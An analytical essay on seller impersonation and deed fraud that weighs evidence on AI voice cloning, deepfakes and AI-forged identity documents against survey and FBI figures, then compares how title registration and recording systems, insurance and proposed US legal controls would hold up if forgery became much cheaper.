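Pipitone (2026) reports in *AI voice cloning is here, and it's coming for closings* that cloned voices have made wire fraud harder to detect. A criminal may copy the voice of someone the victim trusts and ask for payment to a different account. Cloning is less useful for impersonating a seller, because an estate agent who has never spoken to the owner has no voice to compare the impostor's with. An accomplice of roughly the right age would be just as convincing.

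Video calls have a similar weakness. A title company normally compares the face on the call with the photograph on the identity document. If the document is also fake, the two can match without either looking like the owner. With a deepfake, the impostor doesn't need to recruit someone who could pass for the owner.

Even so, most impostors seem to avoid calls. In the 2024 survey, 83% of companies that had encountered fraud attempts said a seller's refusal to meet or take voice or video calls was an at least somewhat common warning sign. Avoiding meetings and calls was still among the leading warning signs in ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study* (2026). If convincing deepfakes were already cheap and reliable enough for routine use, impostors would have less reason to avoid video calls.

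Impostors also have easier options than passing the identity checks in a remote notarisation. Only 7% of companies in the 2024 survey said it was at least somewhat common for an impostor to pass those checks, and far more companies reported fake notary credentials.

### Can AI forge an identity document?

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana. In some tests, a model had to create a document from a written description. In others, it was given an existing document design and had to place it in a realistic photograph, replace the portrait or add text. Vinogradov then examined the results for the details a document specialist would check.

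Documents the models created from scratch often had gibberish lettering or an artificial, cartoonish look. Several models put bears on Californian driving licences, presumably because the state flag has one. Edited documents looked better, but the models smoothed away fine security patterns, distorted tiny lettering and sometimes altered parts they were supposed to leave unchanged. Vinogradov concluded that the models could imitate a document's general appearance but not the physical traces of real printing and engraving.

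The study was a specialist's assessment of selected examples, so it doesn't give a success rate. It used the models as supplied, but a criminal could combine them with other software or use newer ones. Vinogradov warned that blurry or compressed images hide the details an examiner needs, and that some verification systems mainly check whether a document looks right overall.

Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, took a less reassuring view. Their July survey reviewed 53 publications and divided forgeries into four classes by the skill they require:

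- crude copies and manual edits
- forgeries that transplant parts of one document into another while keeping the official layout
- local edits made with AI
- whole documents generated with AI

They found that AI had made sophisticated forgeries available to people without editing skills.

The researchers also tested whether software could spot such forgeries. They used AI editing to create 140 fake identity cards, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They then tested nine models on these 560 images and 136 images of genuine documents. The models included specialised detectors and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

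At their default settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the fake images. Stricter settings caught more fakes but also rejected more genuine documents. At a setting that let through only 1% of fakes, even the best model rejected 73% of genuine documents, so a title company using it would turn away most honest sellers. At a setting that let through 10% of fakes, the best model still rejected 26%of genuine documents.

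The researchers called this a stress test because none of the models had seen these document designs before. Several images showed the same card, so the effective sample was smaller than 696. The test did not cover the passport-chip checks in HM Land Registry's digital standard, which an AI-generated image cannot pass.

The survey found that AI is less accurate at inserting text into identity documents in some non-Latin scripts, which gives owners some protection in countries that use them. In 200 attempts, AI produced correct lettering in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Owners in the United States, England and Australia get little protection from this because their identity documents are in English.

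The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they asked different questions. Vinogradov asked whether a specialist with a good image could find flaws, and Das and colleagues asked whether software could reliably separate fake documents from real ones. Neither question covers an estate agent looking at an emailed copy of a licence. Moneywise describes an agent named Shaw who asked a seller for documents, received copies of fake driving licences and began looking for a buyer. The account does not mention AI, and the forger may not have needed it.

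Fake documents have become cheaper. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground site that sold images of passports and licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Das and colleagues call these documents AI-generated, but Vinogradov suspects that such sites rely mainly on stored templates and ordinary image editing, with AI supplying details such as portraits and signatures. If Vinogradov is right, AI is only part of the reason the documents sold for as little as $15.

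### Buyers, money and the owner's silence

To sell the $400,000 house, Impostor must find a buyer with $100,000 in cash and a lender willing to supply the rest. AI can write the advertisement, but the buyer still has to want the property, compare it with others and arrange the money. Impostors often speed this up by cutting the price. In the 2024 survey, 74% of companies said a price below market value was at least a somewhat common warning sign.

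Collecting the money is also difficult. The FBI's June warning describes impostors who have the proceeds sent to a complicit lawyer in another state. Such an accomplice may want a share and can lead investigators to the others. AI may help by producing documents for opening bank accounts. American authorities issued alerts about this use in 2024, according to Das and colleagues. But the account holder still has to move a large payment before the bank or the victim stops it.

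The impersonator must also keep the owner from learning of the sale, but a sale requires publicity, and a neighbour who sees a sign or an online listing may ring the owner. The FBI advises buyers to send a certified letter to the owner's address in the tax records, and a forged email can't intercept that letter.

Impostors deal with this problem mainly by choosing property that nobody is watching. Inman reports that in a 2025 National Association of Realtors survey of estate agents' association leaders, 62% of title fraud cases over the previous year involved vacant land and 12% involved owner-occupied homes.

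If AI makes it easier for an impostor to approach people but leaves these later steps almost as hard as before, attempted frauds should rise faster than completed ones. An impostor who fails with one title company can try the next with little extra effort.

### Where an invented person is useful

An impostor needs a real owner's name, but the owner can be someone who died recently, because the record may still show their name and they cannot object. ALTA's 2026 survey found that the property of recently deceased owners was a common target.

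Impostors can combine the owner's real name and birth date with someone else's face, a new email address and a new phone number. This resembles a synthetic identity, but it is still seller impersonation because it depends on a particular owner's name.

A wholly invented person is useful to a fraudster only in supporting roles, such as the sham buyer, account holder or notary described earlier. In June 2026, ALTA and CertifID, a company that sells fraud prevention, briefed American insurance regulators on synthetic identities and AI-enabled schemes, according to NAIC's *Title Insurance (C) Working Group Summary Report* (2026).

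Title companies report that impostors are using more of owners' real data. Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, the share calling the use of the owner's birth date at least somewhat common rose from 53% to 70%, and the share for Social Security numbers rose from 43% to 55%. The same stolen data can help an impostor answer personal knowledge questions, yet Baynes (2026), in *Seller impersonation fraud attempts have more than doubled since 2024*, reports that 86% of respondents now cite these questions as a fraud prevention tool, up 24 percentage points from two years earlier.

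### What the title industry surveys found

ALTA received 783 responses in May 2024 and 245 in spring 2026. The table combines ALTA's figures with those Baynes reports. The percentage for each property type is the share of respondents who considered it at least a somewhat common target.

| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Saw an attempt in the previous calendar year | 28% | 59% |
| Saw an attempt in the previous month | 19% | 45% |
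| Saw three or more attempts in the previous month | 4% | Nearly 25% |
| Paid a related claim, among companies that saw attempts | 16% | About 25% |
| Vacant land | 85% | 82% |
| Vacation homes | 37% | 51% |
| Rental property | 37% | 48% |
| Agricultural land | 23% | 36% |
| Primary residences | 12% | 25% |

These figures suggest a large increase, but the people who answered may not represent the industry. The invitation to the second survey, ALTA (2026), stated that the fraud "is here, it is growing" and named CertifID as the sponsor. Anyone in the title industry could take part, and people who had recently dealt with an impostor had more reason to spend ten minutes on the questions.

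The share of respondents reporting an attempt doubled between 2024 and 2026, but the number of responses fell. If every respondent answered the question, about 220 reported an attempt in 2024 and about 145 in 2026. The share could therefore have doubled because fewer people without a fraud to report took part. That seems unlikely to explain everything, since the share reporting three or more attempts in a month rose about sixfold. Attempts probably did increase, but the surveys cannot show that they doubled.

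The wider range of targets is also hard to interpret. More companies now see attempts on primary residences, which might mean that AI has made impostors more confident or that more gangs are competing for the same vacant plots.

### The FBI's $275 million

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 12,368 real estate complaints in 2025. *Real estate deed theft is surging* (Randall, 2026) puts the reported losses at $275.1 million, up from $173.6 million in 2024. That total covers real estate complaints, though the headline makes it look like a measure of stolen houses.

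The FBI's real estate fraud category covers much more than deed fraud. Its definition, quoted in Inman's *FBI report online real estate fraud is on the rise* (2026), includes losses from property investments and from fraud involving rentals or timeshares. The total therefore includes both people who pay a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist and people who buy land from an impostor. Banker & Tradesman notes that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has no separate statistics for deed fraud.

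The average loss, about $22,200 per complaint in 2025, also suggests that sales of stolen land are a small part of the total, since Buyer and Lender together would lose $400,000 in the running example. But the total leaves out forged deeds that nobody reported to the FBI, so losses from seller impersonation could exceed it.

The figures also don't show a steady climb. Losses rose 59% from 2024 to 2025, but they had been higher in 2022, at $397 million. From 2019 to 2023, the centre recorded 58,141 victims and $1.3 billion in losses, or about $260 million a year. The 2025 total was only about 6% above that average, so much of the increase was a recovery from an unusually low 2024.

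Percentages without counts can mislead in the same way. Moneywise repeats an FBI figure of a 500% increase in vacant land fraud over four years. That could mean an increase from ten cases to sixty, or from 1,000 to 6,000.

The FBI began tracking AI as a separate label in 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints of all kinds referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. National Mortgage News' *FBI* (2026) says the real estate complaints included hundreds of cryptocurrency and AI scams. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, cryptocurrency and AI scams together made up less than about 8% of real estate complaints.

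These labels undercount the use of AI, because a victim may not know that software wrote an email or altered a licence. The FBI also cannot yet show how much AI-related property fraud has increased, because 2025 was the first year it counted such complaints separately.

The FBI's June 2026 warning about vacant land describes fake driving licences and passports, Outlook email addresses, internet phone numbers and, in one case, a fictitious deed that helped convince estate agents. The warning does not mention AI, although AI could have produced some of these items. Impostors were using similar methods long before image generators became widely available.

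### The deepfake in Hallandale Beach

In the best-documented property case involving a deepfake, someone tried in 2024 to sell a vacant lot in Hallandale Beach, Florida, in the name of its owner, Margaret McCartney. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 858* puts the buyer's potential loss at $52,000.

Lauren Albrecht, president of Florida Title and Trust, became suspicious before she saw any video. She told NBC6 that the seller's driving licence was from West Virginia, although the property's tax bills had gone to the Bahamas since 1978. When she asked for a video of the owner, she met resistance and was told that the owner was hard of hearing.

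The company then arranged a Zoom call. According to WSVN's *I don't think any property is safe*, the woman who appeared looked like the photographs on the licence and passport but did not behave normally when people spoke to her. Albrecht told Local 10 News (*‘It shocked me’*, 2024) that it was "a video that was clearly not a person". The sale did not go ahead.

The Real Deal's *Industry fears become a reality as scammers embrace AI* (2024) reports that the face belonged to a 76-year-old woman who had gone missing in California. The impostor had used her photograph for both the fake documents and the video. The call could therefore show that the seller matched the licence, but not that she owned the land.

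Several news organisations covered the case and a named witness described it, so there is good evidence that someone attempted the fraud. The case is weaker evidence that deepfakes work, because the video failed and the tax address had already pointed to the fraud. But the technology has improved since 2024, and a title company that had not checked the tax records might have had less reason to look closely.

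The same database lists a second case, titled "Generative AI Allegedly Used to Facilitate $255,000 Real Estate Fraud Scheme". The use of AI in that case is only alleged, and one alleged case and one failed attempt are limited evidence for claims about a national trend.

### Claims from companies that sell protection

HousingWire's *'An endless battle'* reports that Proof, which sells remote notarisation, says it stopped an impostor from using a deepfake to sell land in Maryland for roughly $100,000. The claim is specific enough to be plausible, but it comes from the company whose product supposedly caught the fraud. Proof's chief executive, Pat Kinsel, was fairly restrained about the scale of property fraud, saying it "isn't always a high-volume issue" but does great damage when it happens.

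Maughan described a remote notarisation in which two people passed automated document checks, but the image became distorted when one of them stood up. Inman explains that this story is a composite of several similar transactions, so it may accurately describe how such frauds work but is not a single real case. Maughan also stressed that only a very small percentage of about four million American home sales involved deed fraud.

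His other examples used simpler methods. One impostor tried to sell a vacant lot in Arizona whose owner lived in another state. The title company discovered the fraud by comparing the seller's contact details with other public data. In another case, someone recorded a deed with a forged notary seal. The title company's staff knew the notary and called her, and she said the signature was not hers.

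Sexton (2026), in *AI is making fraud cheaper and faster*, reports that a study by TransUnion, a credit agency that also sells fraud detection, found that the cost of committing fraud has fallen to nearly zero. That may be true of sending a deceptive message, but not of selling a house, which requires a willing buyer, weeks of negotiation and somewhere to send the money.

Nearly 60% of respondents to ALTA's survey in 2026 called deepfakes "at least somewhat common", but Baynes points out that the survey did not track how often they occurred. Respondents could have based their answers on one suspicious call, a colleague's story or a training course. Randall goes further than the survey when he says that nearly six in ten companies describe manipulated voices and images as a common feature of these frauds.

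### How much of the rise is due to AI

Seller impersonation was already increasing before most of this evidence existed. In September 2023, ALTA's head, Diane Tomb, reported a rise across the country. She linked it to the aftermath of the pandemic and a shortage of homes for sale, which tempted buyers to take shortcuts (Tomb, 2023, *With fewer sellers on the housing market, more scammers are impersonating them*). Online records, stolen personal data and sales in which nobody meets the seller also make the fraud easier, with or without AI. Title companies may also be noticing more attempts because 94% of those in the 2026 survey used several tools they found helpful for detecting fraud.

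England and Wales offer a rough comparison. Criminals there can use the same AI tools, but HM Land Registry's count of fraudulent applications fell by about a quarter in 2025–26. The numbers are small and exclude frauds that failed before reaching the registry. Still, they suggest that easier forgery does not necessarily lead to more forged transfers where a seller has to get past solicitors and registry staff.

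Deepfakes probably explain very little of the American increase so far. Impostors still tend to avoid calls, and the public record contains only a handful of deepfake cases. AI-written messages and cheaper fake documents may explain considerably more, because they help with steps that nearly every impostor must take. No available survey separates their effect from other causes, so any percentage would be a guess. ALTA could reduce the uncertainty in its next survey by asking companies how many attempts they saw, how many involved a confirmed AI fake, and how many ended with a recorded deed.

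## How each rule performs as forgery becomes cheaper

A rule that works for a handful of forged transfers a year may not work for thousands. There is little direct evidence of how any rule performs with that many, because AI has so far raised attempted frauds more clearly than completed ones. But economists have long asked who should bear the loss when two innocent people claim the same property, and several of their answers depend on how often such disputes arise.

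### Who can prevent the fraud most cheaply

A common argument is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Owner is seldom that party, because Owner usually doesn't know about the transaction. Lender is a better candidate because it makes thousands of loans and can build an identity check into each one.

Suppose one loan application in 1,000 comes from an impostor who wants $300,000. The average loss is $300 per application, and a $50 check that catches nine impostors in ten would prevent $270 of that loss. A lender that bears the loss will pay for the check, but one whose mortgage is secure as soon as it is registered saves $50 by skipping it, which costs other people an average of $270.

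*Immediate indefeasibility for mortgagees* (O'Connor, 2009) called this a moral hazard. Written after the financial crisis, it compared the rule with the arrangements that had let banks keep their gains and pass their losses to others. Queensland already made careless lenders risk losing their mortgages, and New South Wales and Victoria later did the same. Carruthers and Skead (*A law for modern times*, 2017) expected the identity checks in Australia's national law on electronic conveyancing to reduce forged mortgages. But they noted that this law has no rule for careless lenders, which leaves the position uncertain elsewhere in the country.

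Alberta tried to apply the same idea to buyers as well as lenders. According to ABlawg (2013), the University of Calgary's law blog, a 2008 amendment appears to protect buyers and lenders only if they made all reasonable efforts to confirm they were not dealing with an identity thief. But the legislature left the statute's other protections for registered buyers and lenders unchanged, so ABlawg doubted the amendment would work.

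Cheaper forgery can also change who is best placed to prevent the fraud. If a fake passport can fool an ordinary person, asking Buyer to inspect one takes time and achieves little. A registry that already has Owner's address might stop the same fraud by writing to Owner. The argument also depends on people knowing that they will bear the loss, which a bank's lawyers do but a family buying its first home may not.

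### Who values the house more

*The Economics of Land Transfer and Title Insurance* (Miceli and Sirmans, 1995) applies the Coase theorem to disputed titles. If bargaining is cheap, the property should end up with whoever values it most, whichever side wins in court. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 to Owner and $450,000 to Buyer, who has moved in and found a school nearby. If the court returns the house to Owner, Buyer can offer $425,000 for it, and both will be better off.

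When bargaining is expensive, whoever wins the land in court is more likely to keep it. Miceli and Sirmans argued that Torrens registration has an advantage in this situation because it leaves the land with the current possessor, who probably values it most.

Both parts of this argument are weaker after a forged sale. Buyer has just lost $100,000 and still owes Lender $300,000, so Buyer cannot offer Owner $425,000 without being compensated first. Buyer may also be the registered owner of a vacant plot they have never visited. Arruñada and Garoupa's *The Choice of Titling System in Land* (2004) criticised this line of research for assuming that the current owner values the land more than the claimant. The argument supports England's rule, which depends on who possesses the land, better than it supports a rule that always favours the latest person to register.

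### Buying without a costly investigation

A third argument favours rules that let strangers trade without investigating each other. *A Question of Title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2008) takes two historical examples from *Information, Uncertainty, and the Transfer of Property* (Baird and Jackson, 1984). In Twyne's Case of 1601, a man sold a herd of sheep but kept looking after it, and the court treated his continued possession as evidence that he still owned the animals. Under the rules that governed English merchants, by contrast, a merchant who bought goods in good faith could keep them even if the seller was a thief.

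Possession is a poor guide to who owns a vacant plot, but a public register can show buyers who has the power to sell. A review of Arruñada's book on registries, *Benito Arruñada, Institutional Foundations of Impersonal Exchange* (2017), explains that such a register allows the law to replace *nemo dat* with a rule that protects good-faith purchasers.

If buyers can't judge titles for themselves, honest sellers suffer too. Suppose half the houses in a town have perfect titles and are worth $400,000, while the other half carry a 10% risk of total loss and are worth $360,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about $380,000. Owners with perfect titles may then refuse to sell, which leaves mostly risky houses on the market and pushes offers down further. Arruñada and Garoupa expected this problem to be smaller under registration than under recording.

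Registration doesn't solve the similar problem of seller impersonation, because buyers may still doubt who the seller is. Honest sellers can avoid a discount only if they can prove their identity in a way that impostors cannot easily copy.

### Does registration suit a riskier world?

Miceli and colleagues modelled how the risk of a claim affects property values under each system. Let θ be the probability that someone makes a successful claim, and A the value of the land alone if there were no such risk. If transfers cost the same under both systems, registration makes the property more valuable by:

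θ²A ÷ (1 + θ)

The risk is squared because of how the model treats insurance. An owner pays a fair premium under either system, and under recording that premium reflects the land's full value. The premium is slightly smaller under registration because the claimant receives the land's market price, which the risk has already lowered.

For land worth $150,000, registration is better by only 15 cents when the risk is one in 1,000, but by about $1,360 when the risk is one in ten. If registration also added $100 to the cost of future transfers, it would be worthwhile only when the risk exceeded about one in 39.

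Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, offered both systems from 1897 to 1996. It introduced Torrens registration because the fire of 1871 had destroyed nearly all its land records, which made old claims a serious danger. Miceli and colleagues found that owners of commercial and industrial properties there tended to choose between the two systems as the model predicted.

Arruñada and Garoupa argue that a register that pays the loser instead of returning the land depends on failures being very rare. A substantial number of failures would bankrupt the system, as happened to Torrens registers in many American jurisdictions. This complicates the apparent case for countries to prefer registration as fraud becomes more common.

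The two arguments concern different risks. In Cook County, the risk came from old claims, many of which officials could settle when they first registered a property. An impostor can forge a transfer at any time after that, so settling old claims gives no protection. The model also leaves out the chance that a registered owner will lose the land to a later forgery, so it can't show that immediate indefeasibility deals better with seller impersonation.

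### When an attempt pays

An impostor has a financial reason to try a fraud when:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

The gain is what the impostor keeps after paying accomplices. The cost includes labour, fake documents and the risk of prison. For everyone else, the important figure is:

yearly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose an impostor who sells a $400,000 house keeps $200,000. An attempt that costs $2,000 is profitable on average only if its chance of success is above 1%. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the chance only has to be above 0.05%, and many properties that were not worth targeting become worth targeting.

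The table shows why the number of attempts can be a poor guide to the damage. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful frauds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts are expensive | 100 | 5% | 5 | $2 million |
| Attempts become cheap, so impostors add 1,000 unpromising targets | 1,100 | 5% for the first 100, 0.1% for the rest | 6 | $2.4 million |
| Impostors learn to beat a check that everyone uses | 1,100 | 20% for all | 220 | $88 million |

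Between the first and second rows, attempts rise elevenfold but losses rise by only a fifth. Estate agents and title companies have far more impostors to turn away, which takes time, but few extra owners or buyers suffer a loss. Between the second and third rows, attempts stay the same and losses rise almost 37-fold. In practice attempts would rise as well, because a 20% chance of $200,000 would attract more criminals.

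### When one broken check affects every sale

Several weak checks can stop most forgeries if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the estate agent, the settlement agent and the registry each miss one impostor in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one impostor in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same digital identity check, an impostor who beats that check gets past all of them. One in ten then succeeds, a hundred times as many, even though each of the three still misses only one in ten.

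A shared check also gives criminals more reason to invest in beating it. Spending $50,000 to defeat the procedure of one small firm that handles a few suitable sales a year makes little sense, but it could be worthwhile if the same method works at thousands of firms. AI adds to this concern because criminals can copy and sell software that beats a face check.

Property systems are becoming more uniform in some ways. Applicants submitted 98% of applications to the English register digitally in 2025–26 (Ahmed, 2026, *Register changes hit 4.6 million as digital applications reach 98%*). Conveyancers who file digitally can still use different identity checks, but the registry's safe harbour encourages firms to adopt one standard, and a flaw in that standard could affect every firm that uses it.

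Forged transfers already come in clusters. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes a group of linked people and companies, some using aliases, whose activities affected 29 applications across London and the South East. That equals about a third of the fraudulent applications the registry identified in 2024–25, though the 29 may have arrived over a longer period.

The same case shows how repetition can expose a fraud. Someone reported suspicious activity at several addresses, which led investigators to the wider group, and staff cancelled the applications. In April 2025 a court convicted the main offender of 76 offences and imposed a ten-year sentence. Once forgers can defeat a check, the loss depends partly on how quickly someone notices the pattern. If a new method produced ten forged sales of $400,000 houses each week, the loss would be $8 million if someone discovered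 it after two weeks and about $104 million after six months.

HM Land Registry's accounts do not test for anything this severe. They estimate how the £33.7 million set aside for unreported errors would change if there were 10% more claims, or if the average claim cost 10% more. A 10% increase in the cost of fraud claims would add about £0.5 million, which implies that fraud makes up around £5 million of the total. A tenfold rise in fraud would add about £45 million and take the provision to nearly £80 million, compared with £49.4 million in the registry's most adverse scenario. The registry warns that its figure is not the maximum possible liability. Projections from past claims are a reasonable basis for accounts, but they give little indication of what would happen if an identity check failed everywhere at once.

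### What a hundredfold rise would cost in England and Wales

In 2024–25, HM Land Registry paid about £400,000 for fraud and forgery and received about 4.4 million applications, so the payments came to 9p per application. The following year, they came to 20p per application, largely because of one expensive claim. The table shows multiples of both figures, which are not forecasts.

| Rise in fraud payments | Using 2024–25 payments | Using 2025–26 payments |
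|---|---|---|
| None | 9p per application, £0.4 million in total | 20p per application, £0.9 million in total |
| Tenfold | 90p, £4 million | £2, £9 million |
| Hundredfold | £9, £40 million | £20, £93 million |
| Thousandfold | £90, £399 million | £202, £933 million |

The registry's income from title registration fees was £382 million in 2024–25 and £474 million in 2025–26. A hundredfold rise would therefore cost between a tenth and a fifth of that income, which the government could cover with a moderate increase in fees. A thousandfold rise would cost more than the entire fee income for 2024–25 and almost twice the fee income for 2025–26.

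Even £90 per application is much less than the roughly $1,680 that an American buyer might pay for title insurance on a $400,000 house. But at the 2024–25 average, a thousandfold rise would also mean about 4,000 paid claims a year, or one for every 1,100 applications. People would probably start to doubt the register well before the government ran out of money.

The calculation excludes losses that the state doesn't cover. Claims also lag behind frauds, so a sudden increase in forgery might not appear fully in the accounts for several years. In that time, a flawed check could let through many more forgeries.

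### What holds the fraud back

A hundredfold rise in successful fraud would be hard to achieve because each forged sale needs a separate buyer or lender with money, an account to receive it and an owner who does not find out in time. AI can write a thousand convincing emails without increasing the number of cash buyers for vacant plots.

Some of these limits should tighten as fraud increases. Buyers may avoid cheap land from a seller they have never met, and banks may hold large payments for longer. People who lend their accounts to criminals may demand a bigger share. Each change would reduce the impostor's gain or chance of success.

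AI also does little to reduce an impostor's risk of prison. The earlier example, in which the cost of an attempt falls from $2,000 to $100, assumes that impostors barely worry about that risk. If $1,000 of the original $2,000 reflected their fear of prison, even free software could at most halve the total. Impostors in a country that won't extradite them may worry much less, though working from abroad can make it harder to collect the money.

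English figures show some growth, but far less than a hundredfold rise. HM Land Registry says it prevented fraud against properties worth more than £194 million between 2020 and 2025, including more than £59 million in 2024–25. If that period covers five financial years, the other four averaged about £34 million, so 2024–25 was roughly 75% higher, though a few expensive London houses could account for much of the difference.

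### Which rules would be stable?

Here, a rule is stable if it meets two conditions when successful forgeries become a hundred times more common:

1. Innocent losers still receive whatever the rule promises them, at a cost that honest users will accept.
2. The extra losses fall on someone who can make forgery harder, so that the increase tends to slow down.

A rule may be stable and still treat victims badly. If it gives the loser no right to compensation, there are no claims that could go unpaid.

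#### Recording with title insurance

Under recording systems, Owner keeps the house however many forgeries there are, and the main burden falls on Buyer's insurer. By the earlier estimate, fraud and forgery of all kinds cost American title insurers 0.7% to 1.5% of premiums in 2025. A tenfold rise in these losses would bring them to between 7% and 15%, which insurers could probably cover by charging more. A hundredfold rise would bring them to between $13 billion and $27 billion, compared with total premiums of $18.5 billion. To cover that, the $1,680 premium on a $400,000 house would have to rise to between $2,900 and $4,100.

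Insurers would probably restrict their cover before charging that much. Sterk argued in *Title Insurance* that their business depends on removing most risks before issuing a policy. An insurer that could no longer recognise impostors might exclude forgery, refuse to insure vacant land or demand that sellers appear in person. Cover for forgeries committed after the policy date already excludes vacant land, which impostors target most. Insurers could not add exclusions to policies they had already sold, so a sudden rise in claims could bankrupt a company with many old policies and small reserves.

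Recording with insurance does well on the second test. Title insurers and their agents often handle the closing, so the industry that pays for a successful forgery can also require better checks. This works less well if buyers go without insurance, because a family that loses $400,000 to a forgery has no later sales in which to use better checks.

Recording systems are also vulnerable to forged deeds that never lead to a sale. Someone who files a false deed out of spite needs no buyer or bank account. If AI helped people file 1,000 such deeds, and each cost $10,000 to remove, owners would face $10 million in legal bills.

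#### Immediate indefeasibility

Immediate indefeasibility does badly on the second test. Buyer keeps the house and Lender keeps its mortgage, so neither loses anything by checking less. Owner bears the loss but can do little to stop a stranger from using their name. Owners might pay for monitoring or keep a small mortgage they don't need, because impostors prefer property without one. These precautions cost money and may only lead the impostor to target someone else's property.

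A compensation fund moves the loss from Owner to the state, which controls the register and can require better checks. The state therefore has a reason to reduce fraud and the power to do so, but checks improve only as fast as officials or legislators respond. Lenders have a more immediate reason to improve their own checks if they lose their mortgages when they are careless. But the Australian rules show that this does little to prevent forged sales.

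The first test depends on how the fund raises money. New South Wales includes a A$4 levy in the charge for each dealing, according to Halid and Hassim's *A comparative analysis of assurance fund vis-à-vis title insurance*. That levy, roughly £2, would easily cover the 9p or 20p that fraud costs per application in England and Wales, but not the £9 or £20 it would reach if that cost rose a hundredfold. A fund with a fixed levy and no public money behind it would eventually fail, as California's did after a single large judgment.

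Without a fund, Owner loses the house and is not compensated. Between 2001 and 2010, Malaysia had immediate indefeasibility and no state compensation. The impersonated owner in the Penang case lost land that the buyer had bought for RM1.8 million. Halid and Hassim note that Malaysia still has no fund, although its courts have adopted the deferred rule. The first innocent buyer may therefore now be the one left with nothing.

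#### Deferred indefeasibility

The deferred rule does better on the second test because Buyer and Lender lose if they deal with an impostor. Lenders can respond by refusing to finance suspicious sales. But buyers may become too afraid to purchase, especially if good forgeries make careful checks almost useless.

Forgers can also avoid a cautious first buyer by using an accomplice as the first buyer. Once registered, the accomplice can pass secure title to an innocent buyer, whose checks on the seller will all match the register. The scheme requires two transactions instead of one, which used to add work and expense. If AI makes the first transfer easier and less expensive to forge, more criminals may think the extra step is worthwhile.

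Scotland's year of possession makes this scheme much slower. Ontario also denies protection to a lender who takes a mortgage directly from the accomplice. The ordinary deferred rule is less stable than it appears, because it removes Buyer's reason to investigate in the situation a well-organised forger would create.

#### Registers that can be corrected

The English system passes the first test fairly comfortably. The Treasury backs the indemnity, and even the hundredfold figures are small compared with the registry's fee income. More disputes would still be expensive. At the 2025–26 average of about £31,000 in costs per fraud claim, 400 claims would involve about £12 million in costs, which the totals in the table already include.

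Its performance on the second test is mixed. The registry pays for successful forgeries and can reject applications, so it has the power to respond. But an innocent lender can receive compensation for a forged mortgage, so it has less reason to check. If criminals beat the approved identity check, the safe harbour may also leave the state paying for many failures without recovering anything from the firms involved. The system is stable only if the registry notices the problem and changes its standard quickly.

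New Zealand pays compensation too, but an owner who wants the land back must go to the High Court and prove manifest injustice. Judges can weigh a few unusual cases carefully, but with hundreds of applications, owners would wait longer and spend more, and buyers would not know whether they could safely improve their houses. Scotland's rules leave less to judges' discretion and would probably be easier to apply to many cases.

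#### The cost to honest sellers

Any of these systems could reduce fraud by checking everyone more thoroughly, but nearly everyone who sells a house is honest. Americans buy about four million homes a year, so a $50 check on each sale would cost $200 million. That is within the estimated $130 million to $270 million that title insurers now pay for fraud and forgery. Since those payments also cover other frauds, the check would probably cost more than it saved. If fraud rose tenfold, the same check could be well worth the money. Arruñada and Garoupa note that individuals may spend more on title protection in general than is worthwhile for society, because part of what one person loses in a title dispute goes to somebody else.

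The fee may also be less than the cost of handling false alarms. If a title company set the best software tested by Das and colleagues to catch 99% of fakes, it would wrongly flag about three in four honest sellers, and the company would have to identify them another way.

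## Legal designs that prevent or reverse forged transfers

If software can't reliably tell a fake licence from a real one, whoever handles a sale needs another way to identify the seller. They can write to the owner at an address on file before the sale, or ask for something only the owner has, such as a secret key. Neither method depends on how convincing a document, face or voice is. American lawmakers have proposed or enacted many other controls in the past few years, but several would fail against an impostor with perfect fakes.

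### The Uniform Law Commission's proposals

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws that American states can adopt, set up a committee in January 2025 to study deed fraud. The committee considered nine controls and recommended seven, according to its draft report, which the Maine State Legislature's commission reprinted. It concluded that no single control would be enough.

| Option | How it would work | The committee's concerns |
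|---|---|---|
| Known filers | Lawyers, title agents and other regular filers register and receive an identifying number. Anyone else files in person with government identification. | Forgers may have false identification. |
| Alerts to owners | The recorder tells the owner when someone records a document against the property. | The forged deed is already on record. If owners have to sign up, those most in need probably won't. |
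| Title freeze | The recorder refuses voluntary transfers until the owner lifts the freeze. | A forger may be able to lift it. Those most in need may not use it. Heirs need a way to unlock it. |
| Flagging by recorders | The recorder marks a suspicious document and may ask for more proof. | Recorders may not want this power, and may flag genuine documents. |
| Alerts to notaries | The recorder tells the notary named on a document that someone has filed it. | The forged deed is already on record. |
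| Codes for notarial acts | The notary gets a code online for each transaction, and the recorder checks it before recording. | An impostor might get into the notary's account. Notaries and recorders may resist the extra step. |
| Faster court action | Victims get a quicker hearing but must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence. | The disputes can be complex, courts are busy, and speed may not suit family disputes. |

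The committee left out tougher criminal penalties because deed fraud is already a crime everywhere and many states have raised them. It also rejected a proposal to let only registered users, such as lawyers and surveyors, search land records online. The restriction would have hindered impostors abroad, but they could have falsely claimed to belong to an approved group. Title searchers now work online, and genealogists and creditors also have legitimate reasons to search the records online.

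The committee was probably right about online records, since data brokers already hold much of this information and a new restriction would not get it back. According to the Maine State Legislature's commission, an advisory group in Virginia suggested a narrower limit that would restrict access to the signatures and notary details on recorded documents. Forgers would find these harder to copy, but anyone could still look up who owns the land.

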